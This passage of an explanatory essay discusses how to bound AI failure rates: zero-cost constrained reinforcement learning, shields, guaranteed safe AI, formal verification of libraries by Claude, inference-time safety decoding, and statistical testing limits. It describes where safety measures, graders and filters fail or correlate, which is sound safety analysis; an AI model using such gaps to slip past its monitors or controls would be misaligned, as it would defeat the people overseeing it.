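The equivalence also holds only at exactly zero. Wagner and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99. At that rate, an agent that causes one unit of harm at the end of every 1,000-step episode has an expected discounted harm of about 0.00004 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). The agent would look nearly perfect by that figure alone, even though it causes harm in every episode.

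### How close training gets to zero

A cost limit of zero causes trouble for training with a multiplier, the adjustable weight on cost. The multiplier falls only when cost is below the limit, and cost can't be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall. This does no damage in the case of the delivery robot that cuts corners, because the robot can stop cutting them. But in a task where any useful movement has some risk, the multiplier can grow so large that the agent does best by standing still. If the multiplier starts low and rises slowly, the agent stays reckless. Wagner and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

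Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has a different problem. It is designed to keep every update within the limit on harm, and when it can't, it ignores reward and reduces harm as fast as possible. Suppose an agent can enter a room where one action earns a reward harmlessly and another sometimes causes harm. As long as the agent sometimes picks the harmful action, staying out of the room reduces harm fastest. CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter, so the agent doesn't get the full reward even though it could earn it harmlessly.

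Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, in which each update has to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available in one small step (75 percent in their main experiments), which leaves room to increase reward. They prove that, if the environment has finitely many states and actions, an idealized version reaches the lowest possible cost in the long run and the highest reward compatible with that cost. If a harmless policy exists, the idealized version's cost therefore approaches zero.

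Real training falls well short of this. Wagner and colleagues trained agents with SB-TRPO and ten older methods on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. They set a limit of zero for the older methods and trained each agent for 20 million steps from each of five random starts. In the four hardest tasks, a robot on a flat surface (the "point") or a wheeled one (the "car") had to push a box to a target or drive to a goal without touching hazards. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, then the "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

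| Task | SB-TRPO | TRPO with a multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push a box | 79% / 0.33 | 78% / −0.49 | 77% / −1.2 |
| Car, push a box | 71% / 0.38 | 89% / −0.19 | 93% / −1.3 |
| Point, reach a goal | 68% / 1.6 | 79% / 0.09 | 86% / −1.3 |
| Car, reach a goal | 66% / 1.4 | 75% / 0.23 | 82% / −0.73 |

CPO had the best safety result of the eleven methods on these tasks, with no violation in 93 percent of episodes, but that still means a violation in one episode out of 14. Its rewards were negative because a robot loses points when it moves away from its goal. In videos of the car task, the CPO agent avoided the area with the hazards. SB-TRPO was the only method with a positive safe reward on all four tasks, but 21 to 34 percent of its episodes contained a violation. A deployer who regards each violation as a catastrophe couldn't use any of these agents.

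Results were much better on easier tasks. A hopping robot trained with SB-TRPO to obey a speed limit earned a reward of 860, and its share of safe episodes rounded to 100 percent. But its average cost was 0.00028, so it must have broken the limit at least once.

These policies probably could not have reached a failure rate of exactly zero, because they draw each action from a bell curve, which gives every possible movement some probability. If some range of movements would take the robot into a hazard, the policy has a small chance of making them, however well it has learned. Designers can remove the randomness when they deploy the robot, but the deployed policy then differs slightly from the one they measured.

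Wagner and colleagues also tested four of the older methods with the limit raised from zero to 15. The largest change was in a swimming robot with a capped speed, where the share of CPO's episodes without violations fell from 99 percent to 0.1 percent. In the point robot's box-pushing task, the four methods' share of safe episodes fell from between 77 and 84 percent to between 58 and 64 percent, while their safe rewards rose from below zero to between 0.24 and 0.48.

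They conclude that relaxing the limit greatly reduces safety without a matching gain in reward. This is clearly right for the swimmer, but less so for a task in which a car earns points by driving in circles inside a boundary. Relaxing the limit in that task reduced the share of CPO's episodes that were safe from 99 to 54 percent, but raised its safe reward from 0.96 to 8.3. Whether that gain justifies the loss of safety depends on how bad it is to cross the boundary.

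Wagner and colleagues say perfect safety is so hard to learn because feedback is sparse. In the hazard tasks, the robot receives a cost only when it touches something, so a near miss produces the same feedback as staying far away. They recommend combining their method with safeguards that operate during deployment.

### Shields

A shield is a safeguard of this kind, since it blocks unsafe actions while the agent is running. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues developed the idea for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A simple example is a warehouse robot that can be at its dock, in an aisle, on an icy ramp or at the bottom of a pit. Being in the pit is the failure.

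| Position | Action | Where the robot may end up |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock |
| Dock | Drive out | Aisle |
| Aisle | Turn back | Dock |
| Aisle | Drive on | Ramp |
| Ramp | Brake | Aisle or pit |
| Ramp | Coast | Pit |

The designer first computes the safe set, which contains the positions from which the robot can avoid the pit forever.

1. Start with every position that is not itself a failure: dock, aisle and ramp.
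2. Remove any position where no action is certain to keep the robot inside the set. This removes the ramp, because braking may end in the pit and coasting always does.
3. Check the smaller set again, since removing one position can make others unsafe. From the dock the robot can wait, and from the aisle it can turn back, so both remain. The safe set is the dock and the aisle.
4. Delete every action that could take the robot out of the safe set. The only one is "drive on" from the aisle.

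In symbols, if Sₖ is the set after k rounds, the next set is

Sₖ₊₁ = {s in Sₖ : some action in s has all its possible outcomes in Sₖ}

and the calculation stops when a round removes nothing.

A cruder filter that blocked only actions that might lead straight into the pit would have let the robot drive onto the ramp. It would then have had to block both braking and coasting, leaving the robot with no permitted action. The shield intervenes earlier, at the last point where the robot can still be sure of avoiding the pit.

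The proof that the shielded robot never falls into the pit takes two lines. The robot starts in the safe set, which doesn't contain the pit, and every action the shield allows keeps it there. So it is still in the safe set after any number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on the policy. The robot could choose its actions with a badly trained neural network or by rolling dice, and it still wouldn't fall in. This is a great advantage over training with a zero limit, because nobody has to analyze the network.

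The shield can also make the robot useless. If the only loading bay is at the end of the ramp, a robot that never drives onto the ramp never delivers anything. Probabilistic shields, such as the one in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Belardinelli, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), allow risk up to a stated total. For example, a designer might accept a 1 percent chance of the robot ever falling into the pit. If braking on the ramp fails once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one fall in ten visits is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.996 percent, and an eleventh visit would take it above 1 percent. A shield that tracks the risk already taken can permit ten visits and then delete "drive on". This gives the designer an upper-bound claim instead of an absence claim, based on a calculation rather than a sample of test runs.

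Wagner and colleagues note that shielding methods can take a lot of computation to run. Some of the robots in their experiments observe 88 numbers at each step. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁸⁸ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one could check them one at a time as in the warehouse. Designers of larger shields have to group states together or look only a limited number of steps ahead.

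### When the model is slightly wrong

The warehouse model leaves out the forklifts. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them knocks the robot into the pit, wherever the robot is standing. The proof is still correct for the model. In the real warehouse, if the risk is independent from step to step, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵀ

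The chance that the robot has fallen into the pit is about 1 percent after 100 steps, 9.5 percent after 1,000 and 63 percent after 10,000. At one step a second, a robot that was proved never to fall will more likely than not be in the pit in less than three hours.

The same formula gives a general bound. If the total probability of the outcomes the model excludes is at most ε in each step, the chance of failure over T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is slightly less than εT. To keep this bound under 1 percent over 10,000 steps, ε has to be at most about one in a million. The proof can't establish ε, so somebody has to estimate it by observing the real warehouse, and the resulting claim is only as reliable as those observations.

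The shield is still worth having because it removes the risk from the ramp completely. But the designer can't report the chance of failure as zero, because the forklifts are still a risk.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, turns this way of working into a general program for AI safety. A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative guarantee that comes from three components:

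- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are unacceptable
- a verifier, which produces the assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the warehouse, the table of positions and actions is the world model, "never in the pit" is the specification, and the calculation of the safe set serves as the verifier. The assurance can be either a proof that the specification is never violated or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, so a probabilistic shield also fits the definition.

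The obvious objection is that nobody can write a complete world model for a system that talks to the public or acts on the internet. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model need only cover the effects relevant to the specification, and that where feasible it should err on the side of caution by including outcomes that may be impossible. In a warehouse, a cautious designer who doesn't know the forklifts' routes could assume that a forklift may appear anywhere outside the dock. A proof based on that model would hold for any actual routes that stay clear of the dock.

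This is a good answer when there is a safe place to retreat to. If the designer had assumed that a forklift might appear in the dock too, no position would have been safe, and the calculation would have returned an empty set. The more hazards a designer has to guard against, the fewer actions can be proven safe. A fenced-off robot arm may have a useful set of provably safe movements. For a chatbot, sufficiently cautious assumptions would include the possibility that any information might reach someone who will misuse it, and then the only permitted answer would be a refusal.

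The specification faces a similar objection, because the kind of behavior OpenAI's monitor flags is much harder to formalize than "never in the pit". Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them. A designer with five candidate definitions of harm could require the system to satisfy all five. This helps if the definitions have different gaps, but if all five overlook the same harm, the system can cause it and still satisfy them all.

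Some people doubt formal verification because of its record in ordinary software. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been verified, because verified systems still have bugs and people mean many different things by "verified". *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes one such case. In October 2025, two companies announced that they had partnered to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but the system still had a bug.

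Supporters of verification can reply that engineers can extend a proof to cover more of the system. The security company Zellic has tried to do this by working on compiled programs, the form that a processor executes. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that covers the behavior of a whole Linux process from start to finish. Unlike a proof about source code, a proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the code correctly. Extending the proof leaves people with less to take on trust, although they still have to trust the description of the processor.

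### Proofs about 123 software libraries

For a long time, the most practical objection to ruling failures out was the amount of work it took. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that formal verification historically took years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most real projects. In the work Anthropic published with the company Theorem on October 22, 2026, its model Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

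Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Each test implies that the program should exit normally on any input, but fuzzing checks this one input at a time. Anthropic rewrote these expectations as theorems about all inputs below 64 MB. For 239 entry points (places where a test hands data to a library), Claude proved that the program exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or the failure of an assertion, a check that programmers build into their own code.

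The number of cases for Dijkstra's multiplication circuit has 17 digits, while the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. No amount of fuzzing could have tested more than a tiny fraction of the inputs these proofs cover.

The fuzzing had also missed important errors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, mentions hundreds of errors that Claude found and prepared fixes for during the work, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. Attempting a proof is a good way to expose such errors because a false theorem can't be proved. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* points out that proving the theorem false gives a concrete counterexample, which shows the programmer where the code goes wrong.

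These proofs can be relied on without trusting Claude, because a small program in the proof system Rocq checks every step and rejects any proof with a mistake in it, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. This automatic check matters a great deal because no human is going to read so many lines of proof. OpenNET gives the total as about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

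What people do have to trust is the theorem and the model of the computer, and both have limits:

- The model describes a program that runs in a single thread, contains all its own code and has a fixed amount of memory. The guarantee doesn't cover errors that come from several threads running at once, from code loaded while the program runs or from faulty hardware.
- The proofs are about versions of the programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Leip notes that x86 processors are much more common in practice and harder to model. A user who runs the same library on an x86 machine is running a different compiled program.
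- The proofs cover the 239 entry points only, and EconoTimes adds that they don't establish that the libraries have no other bugs. A function that quietly returned the wrong answer would satisfy a theorem about crashes.

Claude also proved some stronger theorems. One shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method conforms to the published standard, so it covers correct behavior as well as crashes. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal account of how standard Python behaves. The proof replaced testing of the interpreter, but the developers still needed to test the formal account, which might have been wrong. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining 850 or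 so were known edge cases.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions, as proofs become easier to produce. They discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, told a Claude model to formalize one of the company's software toolkits and received 16 proposed code changes that fixed real bugs. They welcome the result as bug-finding but say it doesn't show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof shows only that the model of the code meets the specification. If an AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, the checker catches errors only in the proof, so a person still has to read the other two.

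### Proofs about code and proofs about behavior

The theorems in Anthropic's project show that certain libraries don't crash. None of them is about Claude's own behavior, and they would be just as true if Claude were dishonest or careless in everything else it did. A deployer would therefore be mistaken to cite them as evidence that Claude behaves well.

The distinction is easy to miss because a language model is also software. Engineers could in principle prove that the program that runs a model never crashes on any prompt below 64 MB. But the proof would hold both for a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison and for one that always explains it, because both run on the same program and differ only in their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. To prove that a model never gives harmful answers, engineers would need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer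 and a way to reason about how the weights turn any possible prompt into an answer. They have neither for the kinds of harm that chatbot deployers worry about.

Proofs about code can still protect people from an AI system that writes code. If a coding agent has to supply a checked proof with every program, users don't need to trust the agent about anything the specification covers. The proof doesn't protect them from anything outside the specification, so a program that provably never crashes could still send their passwords to a stranger.

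Engineers can also verify the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an agent can delete files only through a small program that rejects any request outside one folder. A proof that this program works as intended would limit the damage whatever text the model produced, just as a shield protects a robot with a bad policy. The agent could still delete the wrong file inside the folder. The proof also wouldn't help if someone had accidentally given the agent another way to reach the disk, much as a misunderstanding left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet.

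### Almost-sure safety in a chatbot's answers

One line of work does aim for a guarantee about the answers themselves. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, February 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, a method that controls which tokens a language model outputs without changing its weights. In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability 1.

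The method treats writing an answer as a CMDP in which each token is an action. A safety cost applies to partial answers as well as finished ones, so the system can detect trouble before the end. The answer has a total budget d for this cost, and a tracker z holds what is left of it. It starts at z = d, and after each token it changes to

z ← (z − cost of the token)/γ

Dividing by γ only adjusts for discounting. With no discount (γ = 1) and a budget of 10, an answer whose first three sentences use 0, 4 and 3 has 3 left. A next sentence that used 5 would exceed the budget, so the system has to choose one that uses less.

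The guarantee holds because Ji and colleagues make the penalty for an answer infinite as soon as z, the remaining budget, reaches zero or less. If a policy had any chance of using up the budget, its expected penalty would be infinite, so a policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability 1. This is a much stronger condition than the limit on average cost in Safe RLHF, because every answer has to stay within the budget on its own, and more harmless answers can't offset one that exceeds it.

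It depends on costs never being negative, as does the equivalence at a limit of zero. Ji and colleagues consider this a natural assumption, since unsafe text normally incurs a penalty. But if a designer used the scores of Safe RLHF's cost model without raising the negative ones to zero, the negative scores of several harmless sentences in an answer could offset the positive score of a dangerous one.

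In practice, the infinite penalty becomes a large finite number. A small neural network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to estimate how the rest of the answer will turn out. The system generates several continuations and keeps the ones with the best estimates. Each step is an approximation. The critic can be wrong, and the several continuations may not include a safe one.

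InferenceGuard achieved a safety rate of 100 percent with Beaver-7B-v3, a chatbot that had already gone through Safe RLHF. With Alpaca-7B, which had not, the rate was 91.04 percent, so about one answer in 11 was still unsafe. That is far below probability 1, in the case where a guarantee would have been most useful.

Even a perfect implementation would guarantee only that each answer's measured cost stays within the budget. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, separate language models trained to score safety assigned the costs. Such models make errors, as the cost model in Safe RLHF did. If one of them gives a harmful answer a cost of zero, the decoding method will output that answer without breaking its guarantee.

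## The case for bounding the failure rate by testing

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, and training that makes harmful answers rarer doesn't measure how many are left. Testing can't show that failures are absent, as Dijkstra pointed out, but it can show with a stated confidence that they are rarer than a given rate. A deployer can often make a decision on that basis.

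Suppose the chatbot with 10 million requests a day answers questions about museums, and its deployer will accept 1,000 wrong answers a day. The failure rate has to be no higher than one in 10,000. Whether it is one in 20,000 or zero doesn't affect the decision to deploy. About 30,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that the rate is low enough. The testers need only a rule for recognizing a failure and a sample of requests that resembles the real traffic, not a model of the world or an understanding of the network's weights.

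### The rule of three

If a model fails on each request with probability p, and the tests are independent (the result of one has no bearing on the others), the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and that of 1 − p is nearly −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the true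 death rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

The rule is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also covers tests with failures. If k of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5 percent. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The same calculation gives the bound of roughly one in 1,200 for the 34 flags in 54,218 tasks that OpenAI reported for Astra.

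At 10 million requests a day, the rule gives the following results.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 213 billion | 1 in 71 billion | 0.00014 |

The largest test set that Kaur reviewed contains 2,100 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 701, which would still allow more than 14,000 failures a day even if the prompts had come from ordinary traffic. The true rate might be far lower. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of the interval is always zero after a clean result. The test therefore can't distinguish a perfect model from one whose failure rate is just under the bound.

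Running the 3 million tests needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million is easy, since that is only seven hours of this chatbot's traffic, but grading them is harder. At a minute each, grading would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. An automated grader is much faster but misses some failures. If it catches only half of them and finds none in the tests, the one-in-a-million bound applies only to the failures it can catch, and the bound on all failures is two in a million.

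The last row shows the failure rate that gives a 95 percent chance of a year without a failure. To support a claim that the rate is that low, the deployer would need 58 years of traffic without a failure.

### What the 95 percent refers to

"95 percent confidence" describes the testing procedure, though readers tend to take it to mean a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to bound the false-alarm rate of a detector of AI-written text, notes that the formula gives no probability for the rate itself.

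Suppose a lab tests 100 models on 2,995 requests each, the smallest number for which a test with no failures puts the bound below one in 1,000. Ten of the models almost never fail, and the other 90 fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 requests. All ten good models pass, and so do about 5 percent of the others, which is four or five models. Nearly a third of the models that pass are therefore over the limit, although the lab has made no mistake. To calculate the probability that a particular model is below the limit, the lab would also need to know what share of the models it tests are good.

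One condition of the procedure is that testers fix the number of tests in advance. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that a simulated robot fails in fewer than 5 percent of episodes. *CORE-RL* also recommends starting small and adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. That saves effort, but the ordinary formula no longer applies if testers use the results to decide when to stop. A robot that fails in 5 percent of episodes has a 10 percent chance of completing 45 without a failure. If testers respond to a single failure by extending the test to 77 episodes, which would be enough for a pass with one failure, the robot's total chance of passing rises to 14.5 percent. Sequential statistical methods allow for such extensions, and testers who want to stop early should use one.

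Tests with a common origin are a bigger problem. Suppose a team produces 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, and the model handles all prompts from a given template the same way. The team has in effect run 30 tests, so if the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Adding bounds together also gives a total that is too cautious, an objection that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises against the rule of three. Suppose a deployer runs 3,000 tests for each of ten kinds of failure, and all of them come out clean. The rule bounds each failure rate at one in 1,000, so the ten bounds add up to one in 100. But all ten rates are very unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. The chance that all the tests come out clean depends only on the sum of the ten rates, and bounding that sum directly gives one in 1,000.

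### A million years of testing

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the limits of this method decades ago. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many safety-critical systems.

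Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to check a requirement of this kind in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but test budgets for these expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

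Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 1,000 more is 50 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes a failure-free record 19 times as long as the period ahead, so the chatbot's deployer would need 19 failure-free years to be 95 percent sure of one more. The rule of three requires 58 failure-free years, partly because it adds a confidence requirement on top of the 95 percent chance. Littlewood and Strigini note that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten, and that neither can close a gap of several factors of ten between what engineers can test and what they need to show.

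Chatbots are easier to test than flight computers because running 10,000 copies of a chatbot at once is routine, but people also use them far more. The number of tests matters relative to the number of uses the claim has to cover. Butler and Finelli's own exception is a system that receives one input a month and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. It needs only 16 days of testing to reach the region they call ultrareliable. An AI system that makes one major decision a month is therefore a better candidate for a very low bound than a chatbot with 10 million requests a day, provided that someone can tell a bad decision from a good one. Butler and Finelli warn that judging an output often takes longer than producing it.

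### Fixing the failures that testing finds

Testers usually repair the faults they find. This speeds progress at first, because the most frequent faults come to light first, but each later repair removes a rarer fault and takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this with records from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

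Butler and Finelli looked at six programs whose failure rates other researchers had measured after each repair. In one, removing six faults cut the failure probability per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The trend might not continue, and extrapolating beyond the tests has other problems.

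A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. This is awkward for AI developers because retraining can change billions of weights at once. The 3 million clean tests of last month's model bound only that model's failure rate, so the deployer has to argue separately that the retrained model is no worse.

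A developer's good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a developer's last n systems all met a goal, and an observer starts with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next system meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1-in-12 chance of missing the goal.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers can also try to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose three teams separately write the same program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Each version's failure rate is high enough to measure, so this approach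 seems to avoid the million years of testing.

The problem is the assumption that the versions fail independently. Without it, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

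The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with a filter. Suppose tests show that the chatbot gives a harmful answer to at most one request in 1,000, and that the filter misses at most one harmful answer in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a bound of one in a million after about 6,000 tests, provided the filter works as well on this chatbot's harmful answers as on those in its own test. It may not, because a request unusual enough to make the chatbot fail may also produce an answer that the filter misses. Testing the chatbot and filter together avoids this assumption, but takes 3 million tests to establish the same bound.

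### The probability that there are no faults

Airliners do fly with software that nobody has tested for a million years. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why certifying it can be reasonable. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets up to 71 objectives for reviewing and checking a program. These reviews don't measure a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues suggest that they give an assessor grounds for believing that the software has no faults at all of the kind that could cause a catastrophe. If P₀ is the probability that there are no such faults, and q is the probability of failure on each demand (such as a flight) if there are, the chance of surviving n demands is

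P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but P₀ doesn't depend on n. Suppose P₀ is 90 percent and q is one in a million. The chance of surviving a million demands is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94 percent. At 10 million demands a day, the chance of surviving one day is 90.0005 percent, and the chance of surviving a year is 90 percent. A system known to have a one-in-a-million failure rate would almost never survive a day.

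A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is too high for an airliner, so the assessor needs a higher P₀, and also needs failure-free operation as protection in case the software does have faults. A faulty program with a large q would probably have failed in the tests already, and one with a tiny q would probably survive the next period too, so the worst case lies in between. The assessor can calculate it without knowing q. With P₀ at 90 percent, software that has never failed has at least a 97.4 percent chance of surviving as many demands again. In that worst case, a faulty program would have had about an even chance of passing the tests. For ten times as many demands as in the record, the chance of survival is at least 92.7 percent. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion would put these chances at 50 percent and 9 percent.

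This is still not enough to cover an aircraft type's whole life, because manufacturers make perhaps 1,000 test flights and the type may go on to make 100 million to a billion. Rushby and colleagues answer that, for certification, the test flights need only support the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. A chatbot's deployer could do the same by releasing a model to a small share of users and expanding as long as no failures occur.

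The weak point is P₀, which Rushby and colleagues propose to estimate by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems approved under the same objectives would ever fail, or by counting approved systems that have never failed. They present this as a research plan and acknowledge weaknesses in both methods.

For a language model, P₀ is probably close to zero, at least for harmful answers. A model that chooses its words partly at random gives some small probability to a huge range of answers, including harmful ones. If P₀ is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ, and the deployer must again rely on the number of tests alone. The method suits the ordinary software around a model much better, such as the small program that keeps an agent's deletions inside one folder. Engineers can review that program or prove things about it, which gives them grounds for a high P₀.

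### Planning for the least favorable beliefs

The 97.4 percent figure comes from conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests, and then updates it with the results. Few assessors have enough evidence to justify such a detailed prior. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "a 90 percent chance of no faults", and uses the least favorable prior consistent with them.

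Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply this approach to doubts about whether tests are independent. They describe the tests with two numbers: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean tests in a row is then

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

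If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A clean result then provides about as much evidence as a tenth as many independent tests, so a bound of one in a million takes 30 million tests. If λ is 1, the tests either all pass or all fail, so the chance of a clean result is 1 − x regardless of the number of tests. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99 percent chance of passing them all.

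One in 10,000 was the target for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. Salako and Zhao imagine three assessors who are between 60 and 83 percent confident, before any testing, that such a system meets its target. Each also allows a 5 percent chance that failures tend to cluster. Under the usual assumption of independence, their confidence rises toward certainty as the system passes more tests without failure. Under the least favorable beliefs, it rises more slowly, peaks and then falls toward zero.

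Surprisingly, more clean tests can reduce confidence, as a simpler example shows. A deployer is 95 percent sure that a model fails once in a million requests and that the tests are independent. The deployer assigns the other 5 percent to the possibility that the model fails once in 1,000 requests and that the tests all pass or fail together.

| Clean tests | Probability of the favorable explanation |
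|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 3 million | 49% |
| 10 million | 0.09% |

Even the good model should have failed about ten times in 10 million tests. A record with no failures is so unlikely for that model that the deployer should suspect the tests. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be easier than real use, or that the check for failures may be missing them. In a follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they find that a record with some failures can inspire more confidence than a clean one.

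The fall all the way to zero happens only if the assessors hold the rather extreme beliefs that perfect clustering is possible and perfect software is impossible. Salako and Zhao report much better preliminary results when the software has some chance of being free of faults. A deployer can also remove some causes of clustering by drawing test requests at random from several months of traffic and running each in a fresh conversation. That doesn't help with a grader that misses the same kind of failure every time, so it's worth adding some known failures to the tests to see whether the grader catches them.

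In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad extended the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They return to independent tests and derive a general formula for the worst-case chance that software will handle its next m demands without a failure, including when some earlier tests failed. Under a prior that treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also be handled without one. An assessor who uses only the probabilities which that prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate needs 46,861 for the same claim. For the other ranges and claims they tried, the requirement was between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands, or roughly ten times as much testing.

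With some initial beliefs, a single failure rules out any useful guarantee. Suppose an assessor says only that there is a 90 percent chance the software has no faults, and then sees it fail. The software must have a fault, but the assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty version might fail. In the worst case it fails almost every time, so the guaranteed chance of future success is zero, however many demands the software has handled correctly. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, arguing that the zero shows which unfavorable conclusions the evidence has not ruled out.

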